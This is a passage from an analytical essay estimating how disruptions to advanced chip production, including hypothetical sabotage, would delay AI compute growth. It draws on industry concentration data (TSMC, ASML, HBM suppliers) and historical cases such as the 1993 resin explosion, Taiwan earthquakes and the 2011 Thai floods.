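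| 3 | 27 | 19.8 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 81 | 73.8 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 243 | 235.8 | 0.03 | 27.8 | 1.97 |

When output returns to baseline, the delay is transitory, meaning that the lag shrinks over time. The world never makes up the 7.2 units it failed to produce, but that shortage falls from 27% of the baseline stock after three years to 9% after four and 3% after five.

When output resumes from where it stopped, the industry repeats its old growth two years late. Its only output from those two years is the 0.8 units it made during the disruption, which matter less and less over time, so the lag approaches two years and stays there. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes the reverse in a thought experiment where a short burst of faster progress leaves everything a year ahead of where it would have been.

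If the industry instead manages one year's worth of expansion during the two bad years, it adds 6 units in year three, and the lag settles at about one year. In general, the lasting delay equals the number of years of growth the industry lost.

The size of the initial loss matters much less. If production stopped completely for two years, rather than falling by 90%, and then returned to baseline, the lag after year three would be 0.32 years instead of 0.28, a difference of about two weeks. A total shutdown with a full recovery delays AI compute far less than a 90% shutdown that also stops the industry from expanding.

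The lag would keep getting longer if growth never returned to its old rate. Suppose output restarts at 2 units but then only doubles each year, perhaps because investors are wary of building factories that someone might attack. The lag would be 2.1 years after year four and 2.5 years after year five.

METR's forecasts of time horizons are similarly sensitive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) starts from a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 model and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. If the true starting horizon were half as long, one more doubling would be needed, adding about seven months. If each doubling took 50% longer, the forecast would slip by 2.4 years.

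Neither recovery in the table is very realistic. To return to baseline at once, output would have to jump from 0.6 units to 18, a thirtyfold rise in a year. That could only happen if the industry had kept building and equipping factories as planned during the disruption. For output to resume from where it stopped, the industry would have to do no useful expansion for two years, even with customers desperate for chips. Recovery from most disruptions would probably fall somewhere between the two, depending on what limits the growth of chip production.

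In this example, a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The stock grew from 1 to 1.8 during the disruption, which looks like an 80% rise in AI compute. Without the disruption it would have reached 9, so the true effect is 1.8 − 9, a loss of 7.2 units. Greenland's formula gives the error as 9 − 1, or 8 units, which is larger than the effect. Output figures have the same problem. If the stock was already tripling each year, the industry added about 0.67 units in the year before the disruption. The 0.6 units it made in year two would look like a 10% fall, although output was 90% lower than it would have been without the disruption.

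These lags are all delays in compute. They equal delays in AI only if progress depends solely on the stock of compute, an assumption a later section examines.

### Mistakes that distort the comparison

Many estimates treat the baseline as certain, which is risky for future milestones. Whitfill and colleagues made two forecasts without sabotage, one extending past growth in compute and the other using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2029 in the first forecast and in 2033 in the second. At 80% reliability the gap is seven years. An analyst who modelled sabotage using OpenAI's projections and compared the result with the simple trend would attribute to sabotage years of delay that came from slower spending. The histories with and without sabotage have to use the same assumptions, and the calculation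 is worth repeating for several baselines.

Growth in compute has already varied a good deal. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Slower growth lengthens transitory delays, because the industry takes longer to outgrow the chips it lost. If the stock in the worked example doubled each year instead of tripling, the same two-year disruption followed by a full recovery would leave 5.3 units instead of 8 after year three. The lag would be 0.6 years, twice as long as with tripling.

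Ignoring substitution is another common mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard philosophical puzzle in which two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds his fire because he sees the first one shoot. The first assassin caused the death, but the dictator would have died even if she hadn't fired. Likewise, a factory may have made the chips behind an AI system, but the system might not have come much later without that factory, because other suppliers might have made the chips or developers might have taken them from other uses.

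In *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, this kind of response cancels much of the delay. In the model, a government can give nine-tenths of the country's surviving computing power to its leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of an attack on both chip production and existing data centres. After an attack on chip production alone, the leading developer could have more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

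I would treat that result with some caution. The model assumes that the attacked country keeps to its original building schedule whatever it costs, which favours a quick recovery, though the post concedes that private investors would probably be frightened off. The post also says that the fears behind an attack would push governments to nationalise computing power anyway. If they did so without an attack, the baseline would include the concentrated compute too, and it would offset much less of the delay.

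A rise in chip prices, which people sometimes count as a delay, is a sign of scarcity, but it slows AI only if developers end up with fewer chips. A rich developer might pay double and buy the same number, while one with a fixed budget would get only half as many new chips. In the worked example, if every developer had a fixed budget and prices doubled for a year, the stock would reach 2 units instead of 3, a lag of a little over four months. The lag would then shrink if prices returned to normal and purchases to their baseline level. High prices also give chipmakers a reason to expand, which can help supply recover.

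The last mistake is to conclude that sabotage was worth doing after comparing it only with doing nothing. Greenland points out that smoking a pack a day causes lung cancer compared with not smoking, and prevents it compared with smoking two packs. Both comparisons are correct, but they answer different questions. *Are social causes so different from all other causes?*, a reply to Greenland, agrees with him that public health studies should compare the available actions directly, with inaction as only one of them.

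We can tell whether sabotage would have caused a delay by comparing it with the baseline. To decide whether anyone had a reason to choose sabotage, we also need to compare it with the best lawful alternative, such as export controls or a treaty. If sabotage would have delayed AI by two years and a treaty by 18 months, the extra six months would have to justify all the harm that the treaty would have avoided.

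Advocates of lawful alternatives must be just as careful to show that governments would have signed an agreement, because an unsigned one would have delayed nothing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an American company develops a system that can do almost all remote work and China threatens war if the work continues. The two governments then agree on monitoring to check that American AI development is moving slowly. Even in this scenario, it takes a threat of war to get a deal. Lawful limits can also provoke some of the same responses as sabotage, such as the push for a domestic chip industry that Sastry and colleagues worry about.

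A fair comparison multiplies each option's delay by its chance of working. An agreement that would delay AI by four years but has a one-in-four chance of happening gives an expected delay of one year. The delay from sabotage should be discounted in the same way for the chance that it fails, and discounted further if the attack would make a later agreement less likely.

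## How concentrated is advanced chip production, and what limits its growth?

In the worked example, the lasting delay equalled the years of growth the industry lost. The loss would depend on how much of the world's output stops, whether other firms can make the same parts, and how quickly anyone can add capacity. People usually describe concentration with a market share, such as "Taiwan makes 90% of advanced chips", but these figures measure several different things.

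### What the market shares measure

TSMC took a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which cites the research firm TrendForce. This figure excludes memory chips and the processors that Intel makes for itself, but includes cheap chips for televisions and power supplies. Advanced wafers sell for much more than older ones, so TSMC's share of revenue is larger than its share of wafers.

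The 90% figure goes back to an estimate by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. They estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of factory capacity for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) in generations finer than 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the other 8%. The data are now seven years old, and the result depends on the cut-off, which put Intel in the less advanced group and left the United States with no share. Names like "10 nanometre" are now marketing labels that don't match the size of anything on the chip, and Intel's 10-nanometre chips packed in transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7-nanometre ones.

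ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026).

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from three companies. *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives SK hynix half of the revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung and Micron most of the rest. These shares change fast, and SK hynix had 58% one quarter earlier. According to the Korean news report *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026), the investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred this from regional export statistics, so it is a rough estimate.

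HBM is one kind of DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives the Chinese company CXMT 9% of DRAM revenue. CXMT mostly sells ordinary DRAM, so this figure doesn't measure its share of the memory in AI accelerators.

Concentration is hardest to measure in advanced packaging, because published totals include methods used for phone chips, where specialist assembly companies such as ASE and Amkor do much of the work. The totals therefore understate how much AI depends on TSMC, which joins the processor and memory for most of the leading accelerators.

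| Product | What the figure measures | Shares by company | Shares by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking, all generations | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4%, UMC 3.9%, GlobalFoundries 3.2% | Companies based in Taiwan 76.4%, South Korea 5.9%, China 5.4%, United States 3.2% (these five firms only) |
| Logic chips finer than 10 nanometres | Factory capacity, 2019 | Mostly TSMC, the rest Samsung | Factories in Taiwan 92%, South Korea 8% |
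| EUV machines | Sales of new machines | ASML 100% | Company based in the Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (rounded) | Companies based in South Korea 83%, United States 18% |
| DRAM of all kinds | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Samsung 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT 9% | Companies based in South Korea 67%, United States 21%, China 9% |
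| Packaging for AI accelerators | No reliable public total | Mostly TSMC | Mostly Taiwan |

The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives the market shares of the foundries ranked below TSMC. A company's home country is only a rough guide to where its chips are made, since TSMC has factories in the United States, Japan and China as well as Taiwan.

### How the field narrowed

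In the early 2000s, about two dozen companies could make the most advanced logic chips. By the late 2010s, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could. Most of the others chose to drop out. Texas Instruments announced in 2007 that it would stop developing its own advanced processes and rely on foundries. AMD split off its factories in 2009 to form GlobalFoundries. IBM agreed in 2014 to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over IBM's chip factories. GlobalFoundries then abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018, and UMC, the other big Taiwanese foundry, stopped trying to keep up with the leaders at around the same time.

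Lithography also became concentrated. Japan's Nikon and Canon had been strong competitors to ASML, but neither brought an EUV machine to market. ASML spent many years and a large amount of its customers' money developing EUV, including investments by Intel, TSMC and Samsung in 2012.

The main reason is the fixed costs that Gwern described. A chipmaker pays for nearly all of a fab before selling any chips. Suppose a $20 billion fab can process 300,000 wafers a year and has to earn back its cost over five years. It has to recover about $13,000 per wafer at full capacity, but about $27,000 at half capacity. Customers won't pay that much if a busier competitor charges less.

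Developing a new process is a fixed cost too. TSMC's sales in the second quarter of 2026 were about $40.2 billion, compared with $3.26 billion for Samsung's foundry business. If each spent $2 billion a quarter developing the next generation, that would be 5% of TSMC's revenue and 61% of Samsung's foundry revenue. Samsung can cover the difference with profits from memory chips, but GlobalFoundries had no such business.

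Chipmakers also get better with practice, because much of their work consists of finding and removing the causes of tiny defects. A standard formula for the share of chips on a wafer that work, known as the yield, is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A phone processor covers about one square centimetre. An AI processor can cover about eight, close to the largest pattern that a lithography machine can print at once. The formula gives these yields for a leader with 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a follower with 0.2:

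| Chip | Leader's yield | Follower's yield |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 1 cm² | 90% | 82% |
| AI processor, 8 cm² | 45% | 20% |

A foundry slightly behind the leader in quality gets nearly as many working phone chips from each wafer, but fewer than half as many working AI chips. Real yields are higher than these estimates because designers include spare circuits and sell chips with some parts switched off. Even so, a small lag in quality reduces yields most for large chips, which helps explain why AI companies have stuck so closely to one foundry.

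The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied how production experience lowered the cost of making DRAM, a type of memory chip, between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20% each time a company's cumulative output doubled. A company learned three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a rival making one, which favours the largest producer. But little of this learning carried over from one generation of memory to the next, so a leader had to rebuild its advantage each time.

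Intel's recent history fits that second finding. It led the world in logic chips until the mid-2010s, but its 10-nanometre process then ran years late and TSMC passed it. Someone planning to delay AI in 2012 would have faced an industry with a different leader and more companies close behind.

Suppliers also hold much of the knowledge needed to make advanced chips. ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Chipmakers, toolmakers and chemical companies adjust their products to each other over years of joint work, and a lot of what their engineers learn is never written down. A newcomer with enough money for a fab would still have to build these relationships. An established company would have an easier time rebuilding because its suppliers and engineers already know what to do.

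### Why output grows slowly

A fab takes years to build even when nothing goes wrong. John VerWey of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that several hundred fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of about 680 days from the start of construction to being ready for production. American fabs in the 2010s took about 920 days. These figures leave out the planning and permits before construction, and the months of tuning before a fab makes large numbers of good chips. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later.

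The new fabs also need lithography machines. ASML can make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It plans to make 30% more in 2027, or about 85, and is looking into a further 30% increase for 2028, to around 110 a year. It has similar plans for its older immersion machines, which print coarser layers, starting from about 130 in 2026.

ASML still expects to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers want to place orders for 2029 and 2030. In the third quarter of 2026 it sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That comes to about €240 million each. ASML also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, so chip output can grow a bit faster than the number of machines.

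How does this fit with AI compute tripling in 2025? New chip designs get more calculations out of each wafer, and AI companies have been taking a growing share of the wafers. A growing share can only go so far. Suppose accelerators use 10% of advanced wafers today, wafer output grows by 30% a year, and better designs get 40% more computation from each wafer. To triple the computing power of new accelerators every year, their share of wafers has to grow by a factor of

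3 ÷ (1.3 × 1.4) ≈ 1.65

each year. The share goes from 10% to about 16%, 27%, 45% and 74%, and would have to pass 100% in the fifth year. The starting share and the 40% are made up, but any realistic numbers lead to the same problem sooner or later. So AI compute would probably grow more slowly after a few years even without sabotage, and a baseline that triples forever is too fast.

The shortage of chip packaging lasted well over a year, even though everybody knew about it and customers were happy to pay. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that the shortage of AI chips was really a shortage of packaging. He said TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and that expansion should solve the problem in about a year and a half. TSMC told investors in 2024 that it would more than double its packaging capacity that year and hoped to double it again in 2025. Epoch AI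 found that packaging stopped being the main constraint during 2025, so Liu's forecast was about right. Wafer capacity seems harder to expand than packaging capacity.

Memory then became the main constraint on growth. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers, and Micron has told investors that a given amount of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary DRAM. Making more HBM for accelerators therefore leaves less memory for phones and PCs, whose makers will then pay more for it.

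In 2026 this competition temporarily pulled capacity away from AI. 권 reports that SK hynix had trouble getting its newest generation, HBM4, through customers' tests, and that TrendForce says the company switched some capacity to ordinary DRAM while it waited. The switch made commercial sense. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that ordinary DRAM prices jumped in the second quarter, while HBM prices were lower than a year earlier. So wealthy AI buyers don't always outbid other customers for capacity.

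The shortage brought in other suppliers, but mostly for older products. The three big memory makers moved towards advanced chips, and Taiwanese companies filled some of the gap they left. Nanya's DRAM revenue rose 60% in one quarter and Winbond's rose 49%, according to another Korean news report, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Much of the increase in DRAM revenue came from higher prices, so these figures don't measure growth in output.

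Financial risk also makes chipmakers cautious about building factories. Memory makers in particular have a history of building during booms and losing money in the crashes that follow, so chipmakers like to see long contracts before they build. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says chipmakers are now speeding up their plans because their customers are signing such contracts.

### When a share overstates or understates dependence

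A market share tells you how much output would stop if one supplier stopped. It doesn't tell you how much the others could replace. If a company with share s stops producing and everyone else raises output by a fraction g, the output that remains is

(1 − s) × (1 + g)

TSMC's rivals are too small to replace its output quickly, however good they are. If TSMC, which has 72.5% of foundry revenue, stopped producing and its rivals produced 10% more, about 30% of output would remain. Even if they produced 50% more, about 41% would remain. If a company with a 20% share stopped instead, the same 10% increase elsewhere would bring output back to 88%.

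The formula also assumes that one company's chips can stand in for another's. This is roughly true of old chips, whose buyers depend on TSMC less than its overall share suggests. But Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design their accelerators for TSMC's factories. For these companies, 72.5% understates their dependence on TSMC, because most of the remaining 27.5% belongs to companies that couldn't make their current designs.

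Samsung is the closest alternative to TSMC among the foundries. It makes chips in the newest generations and won new orders in early 2026, including for the base layer of HBM stacks. In July 2025 it announced a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla. Yet its share of foundry revenue fell from 12.4% in early 2023 to 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026), a report on the website of a Taiwanese newspaper. Its share fell partly because TSMC grew so fast, and Samsung's revenue has fallen much less. The share therefore understates Samsung's capability, but Samsung would still need far more capacity to replace much of TSMC's output.

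Intel hardly appears in foundry statistics because it mostly makes its own chips. But ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel is making some of its latest laptop processors in high volume with ASML's newest type of EUV machine, which can print finer patterns. The yields match those from the older type. Intel can clearly make advanced chips in large numbers, but it is less clear whether it could make another company's very large AI processors at a reasonable cost, because laptop processors are much smaller and therefore much easier to make without defects.

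SMIC, China's largest foundry, has 5.4% of the market, nearly as much as Samsung, but its technology is less advanced than Samsung's. Export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines, so it makes its most advanced chips with older machines and more processing steps. Huawei uses these chips for AI, so they are useful, though they cost more and perform worse. If a rival's wafers provided half as much computing power as TSMC's, replacing a fifth of TSMC's wafers with them would make up for only a tenth of TSMC's computing power.

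Moving a complex chip design from one foundry to another also normally takes a year or more. Engineers build a design from small circuit blocks that suit one foundry's process. To move it, they have to replace those blocks, lay out much of the chip again, check the timing of its signals, make samples and fix what doesn't work.

Qualcomm seems to have done it faster with a phone processor. At the end of 2021 it announced a version made by Samsung, and in May 2022 it announced an improved version made by TSMC, but work on the TSMC version must have started well before the Samsung one went on sale. So a company can have a second source ready if it pays for one in advance, as Apple did in 2015, when TSMC and Samsung both made the processor for the same iPhone. AI chip companies could do the same, but they would have to pay for two designs, and one of them would probably be worse.

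Memory faces a similar delay because an accelerator maker tests each supplier's HBM with its own processor before buying large quantities. SK hynix's trouble with HBM4 shows that even the market leader can fail to pass these tests on schedule.

AI's dependence on advanced chipmakers has also changed a lot over time, which matters for claims about past sabotage. Nvidia's A100, its main AI accelerator from 2020 to 2022, was made with a TSMC process that didn't use EUV. In the mid-2010s, accelerators took a tiny share of the world's advanced wafers, so AI companies could more easily have outbid phone makers in a shortage. The industry was also less concentrated then. By 2026, AI was taking much more of the output, and fewer companies could make the best chips. A loss of production that would barely have affected AI in 2016 could have affected it badly in 2026, though by then developers also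 had far more chips already running.

### How concentration is changing

Governments have spent heavily since 2022 to get chip companies to build in more places. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $165 billion by March 2025. The total is now $265 billion, with a possible further site in Texas, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI巨頭Anthropic上市文件點名台灣！警告台積電供應風險 自爆曾受影響*. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and finer chips would be in Arizona once it had completed its plans at the time. Most of the rest would be in Taiwan, where TSMC is still building and usually introduces its newest processes first. Its first factory in Japan started volume production at the end of 2024 but makes older kinds of chip, so it adds little to the supply of accelerators.

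These factories spread production over more countries but not over more companies. TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 70.2% to 72.5% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. TSMC also took nearly 79% of the revenue that the ten largest foundries added in that quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). A factory in Arizona would help after an earthquake or blockade that affected only Taiwan. It would help less with a problem that affected all of TSMC, and it can't help much until it is finished and running well.

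Chinese companies are the most likely source of fully separate production. China bought 41% of the machines ASML sold in 2024 and 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its total revenue in 2026, but that includes servicing, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the shares of machines sold.

So far this hasn't increased Chinese foundries' share of the world market. The three biggest together had about 9.7% of foundry revenue in 2022 and 8.5% in the second quarter of 2026. They added plenty of capacity for older chips, but customers' spending went to advanced ones. Their share can fall even as China becomes less dependent on other countries, since China may be making more of the chips it needs while TSMC's prices and sales grow even faster.

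The change is easier to see in memory. CXMT went from 7% of DRAM revenue to 9% in a single quarter of 2026. Herald Business reports that it plans to expand to about 600,000 wafers a month, not far below Samsung's 650,000 to 700,000. Apple has reportedly asked the American government for permission to use CXMT's chips. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint thinks CXMT will eventually join the three big memory makers. But CXMT would still have to make competitive HBM before its growth did much for AI. Counterpoint also expects that CXMT's share might slip as the Korean companies ship more HBM4.

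Chinese EUV machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers had built a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips with it. The government was aiming for 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even 2030 could be optimistic, because ASML needed well over a decade to turn early prototypes into machines that factories could rely on. But the Chinese team knows that the technology works and has hired people who used to work on it.

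On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this dependence to investors when it filed to sell shares to the public. The Tribune reports that the company said in its registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that most of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity is in Taiwan, primarily at TSMC. It listed war, blockade, trade restrictions and natural disasters among the events that could severely disrupt supply. According to 聯合新聞網's report on the filing, the effects could last for years because new fabs take time to build and to pass customers' tests. Anthropic added that projects outside Taiwan "may not produce adequate compute to materially reduce these concentration risks" in the foreseeable future.

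Companies have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong when they sell shares, so a warning like this is weak evidence of how likely a disruption is. It also includes no estimate of how long a disruption would delay AI progress. Anthropic's remarks about the past are better evidence. It told investors that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, and that Anthropic has sometimes not received enough chips on time as a result. A leading AI developer was therefore already short of chips while TSMC's factories were running normally and its sales were at a record high.

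## How quickly did production recover from past accidents and disasters?

No known attack has stopped a large part of the world's chip production, but fires, floods and earthquakes have stopped parts of it many times. Researchers call such events natural experiments because they cut supply without anyone planning it. Measuring their effects still requires a baseline, and in several of these cases prices were already rising before the disruption.

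### The resin explosion of 1993

On 4 July 1993 an explosion destroyed a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Niihama, Japan, killing one person and injuring three. The factory made an epoxy resin for the plastic cases of memory chips. It supplied more than half of the world's needs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993), and other reports gave figures from 60% to over 90%. According to the market research firm Dataquest (1993), Japanese companies controlled nearly the whole world market and made 16,300 tonnes a year, of which Sumitomo made 7,500, or 46%.

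Buyers panicked, and Tech Monitor reported that the price of a one-megabyte memory module rose from $33 to between $65 and $72 in about a week. Later that summer, the average price on the spot market, where buyers without long-term contracts shop, reached $89 per megabyte, up from $39 four weeks earlier, according to the newspaper report *REAL CHIP SHORTAGE OR JUST A PANIC*. The report also said police were investigating possible arson, but later accounts describe only a fire and explosion.

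Judging by Dataquest's figures, the resin never ran out because stocks covered far more of the loss than spare capacity in Japan did. Sumitomo's plant was closed for a little under five months and lost about 3,100 tonnes of output. Its Japanese rivals had the spare capacity to make only about 500 tonnes more in that time. Sumitomo had two months of stock, or about 1,250 tonnes if that means two months of its own output. That left a gap of about 1,350 tonnes, a little over four weeks of the whole industry's use, and North American buyers already had eight to ten weeks' supply.

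Substitutes also helped. Jim Handy, a memory analyst quoted in TweakTown's *Industry analyst still unsure of the significance of Hynix fire*, recalls that the industry identified abundant alternatives within a week, but identifying an alternative is easier than getting large amounts of it. Dow Chemical had stopped making the resin in 1991 and refused to restart its Texas plant without some assurance of a profit, because it expected Sumitomo to return and undercut it. According to Tech Monitor, people expected in August that Sumitomo would need at least six months. Sumitomo had resumed production by 1 December, and the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* reported that the danger was over.

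Memory chips stayed scarce for two more years anyway. *Slowing Moore's Law* points to a plateau in memory prices from about 1993 to 1997 as a sign of the fire's lasting effects, though Gwern admits that its impact is hard to see. The dates don't fit well. PC Week's *DRAM Redux?* (1993) covered a memory shortage six days before the explosion, and in March 1995 Dataquest's *Memories Worldwide* dated the start of the shortage to the second half of 1992. Dataquest blamed strong PC sales, the growing amount of memory in each PC, slow investment by Japanese chipmakers, and a delay of about 18 months in the version of the next memory chip that PC makers wanted. It did not list resin as a cause. Handy agrees that other factors kept the shortage going until the end of 1995, although he thinks the fire turned a mild shortage into a solid one.

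High prices then brought in new factories. The Los Angeles Times' *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Up Prices* (1995) reports that Micron was planning a $1.3 billion plant and that Samsung and Texas Instruments were also expanding. By Christmas 1996, 32 megabytes of memory sold for $88, or $2.75 per megabyte, down 58% in six months, according to *Dirt Cheap DRAMs*. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* finds that memory prices fell about tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020. Starting from $33 per megabyte just before the panic, that trend would give about $6.60 at the end of 1996. Prices therefore seem to have more than recovered, although these are rough retail figures and the shortage had already raised the starting price somewhat.

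### Earthquakes in Taiwan and Japan

On 21 September 1999 an earthquake interrupted production in Hsinchu, where Taiwan had 28 fabs. TSMC's output was 20% of normal on the fifth day and 90% on the eighth, according to Semiconductor Digest. If TSMC made nothing for the first four days and then recovered steadily, it lost about six days of production, or 6% of a quarter's output. UMC announced in *Return to Production for 90% of Fab Equipment* (1999) that 90% of its machines were back in production after six days.

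The number of idle days probably understates the loss, because a stoppage can also ruin partly finished chips. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* describes a very brief interruption at a Toshiba flash memory plant in December 2010. The plant was fully running again in two days, but production for the quarter fell by 20%, about nine times what two idle days would explain. World output of flash memory fell by 7.5%. Another short stoppage at a Toshiba plant in 2019 cut world output for the quarter by roughly 16%. Gwern concludes that progress is fragile, but he gives no evidence that flash memory fell behind its long-term trend after either event.

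Memory prices passed $20 a chip two days after the 1999 Taiwan earthquake and dropped to $10 within weeks. An analyst told Tech Monitor that Japanese and Korean memory makers had expected their Taiwanese rivals to take longer to recover. The Register's *October DRAM price round-up* (1999) found that buyers were stuck with more memory than they needed once the excitement had passed.

Most of the rise in memory prices came before the earthquake. Four days before it struck, *Shortage of chips could add 10% to PC prices* (Arthur, 1999) reported that memory prices had quadrupled since July and doubled in the past week. Plants had closed after the Asian financial crisis, and manufacturers were having trouble with a new production method. Comparing prices in July with those in late September would therefore overstate the earthquake's effect.

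Computer makers took longer to recover than the fabs did. In October some analysts feared a PC shortage over the holidays (Moore, 1999, *Chip woes worse?*). According to I-Connect007, Taiwanese PC makers were still dealing with supply delays in early November but could see them ending. By then their main complaint was that phone makers were outbidding them for memory.

The magnitude 7.2 earthquake of 3 April 2024 did much less harm. TSMC had recovered 70% of its tools within ten hours, according to Fortune (2024), and all its fabs were back to normal within three days. It expected to lose about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance (TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss*, 2024), or about half a percent of its quarterly revenue. Memory makers lost less than 1% of the quarter's output (I-Connect007's *DRAM Manufacturers Gradually Resume Production*).

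In *Taiwan's Earthquake*, Hutcheson finds that the earthquake had no measurable impact and credits decades of preparation. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix all stopped quoting prices afterward, but prices barely moved because supplies were ample and demand was weak, according to I-Connect007's *Minimal Initial Damage to DRAM and Foundry Production Lines*. After another Taiwanese earthquake in December 2025, chipmakers used inventory and spare capacity to make up their losses, and the effect on quarterly output was negligible (TrendForce's *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake*).

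The most recent case is the magnitude 7.1 earthquake that struck Kumamoto, in southern Japan, on 28 July 2026. TSMC evacuated its plant there, stopped production, checked the buildings and began restarting in stages within about a day. It also paused some work on a second plant next door. Chip companies expected little immediate effect on supply (Kwon and Hwang, 2026, *TSMC 日 구마모토 강진 여파…삼성·SK 공급망도 촉각*). But a wafer takes four to five months to become finished chips, so any loss of quality in wafers in production that day might not show up until the end of the year. The plant makes older kinds of chip, so we would have learned little about AI accelerators even from a long closure. The second plant is due to make much more advanced chips from 2028.

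### Did the Thai floods set hard drives back two years?

The floods in Thailand in 2011 did far more lasting damage. Estimates of how much of the world's hard-drive production they affected range from a quarter (*Slowing Moore's Law*) to nearly half (*Farming Hard Drives*, by Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives in bulk). Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December 2011 and expected others to follow in March. The industry's shipments didn't recover until September 2012, about 11 months after the worst of the flooding.

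Gwern used shop prices to estimate how far this set progress back. He assumed that the price of storage normally halves every year, a rule of thumb known as Kryder's law. In March 2011 he had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51. A year later the same capacity should have cost about $25, but it cost about $100. To turn the gap into time, we count how many halvings separate the two prices:

delay = halving time × log₂(actual price ÷ expected price)

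= 1 year × log₂(100 ÷ 25) = 2 years

One year of the delay comes from prices not halving, and the other from prices doubling, which returned them to their level a year before his purchase.

This calculation uses a price from the middle of a shortage to measure progress. Drives cost more in March 2012 because they were scarce, though manufacturers still knew how to make them cheaply. If prices had returned to the old trend once the factories reopened, the two-year delay would have disappeared. Gwern knew this and made forecasts to check. He made the pessimistic assumption that prices would start halving every year again from their new, higher level, without catching up to the old trend. This gave 79 gigabytes per dollar for August 2014, but the best he could find was only 33.

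Backblaze's purchases provide a separate check on Gwern's answer and agree with it. Backblaze paid 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011. By November, the price of the drive it usually bought had risen from about $130 to $249. In a review two years after the floods, Backblaze reported that its costs had only just returned to 4.4 cents per gigabyte, in September 2013. That put its costs two years behind the earlier trend, however fast prices had been falling.

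The agreement is partly luck, because Kryder's law was already too optimistic. Backblaze paid 11.4 cents per gigabyte in early 2009, so by the time of the floods its costs had been halving about every two years. With that halving time, Gwern's 1.5-terabyte drive should have cost $36 in March 2012, and his formula gives a delay of nearly three years:

2 years × log₂(100 ÷ 36) ≈ 2.9 years

His own later prices also point to about three years, since he couldn't match the value of his 2011 bargain until March 2014.

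This method becomes unreliable over longer periods. Backblaze was paying 1.4 cents per gigabyte by November 2022, according to its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*. Its costs had halved only about every five and a half years since September 2013. At the pre-flood pace, they would have reached 1.4 cents in early 2015, so the same method would give a delay of nearly eight years by 2022. Something other than the floods must have caused most of that delay, because the industry had cleaned up after them a decade earlier.

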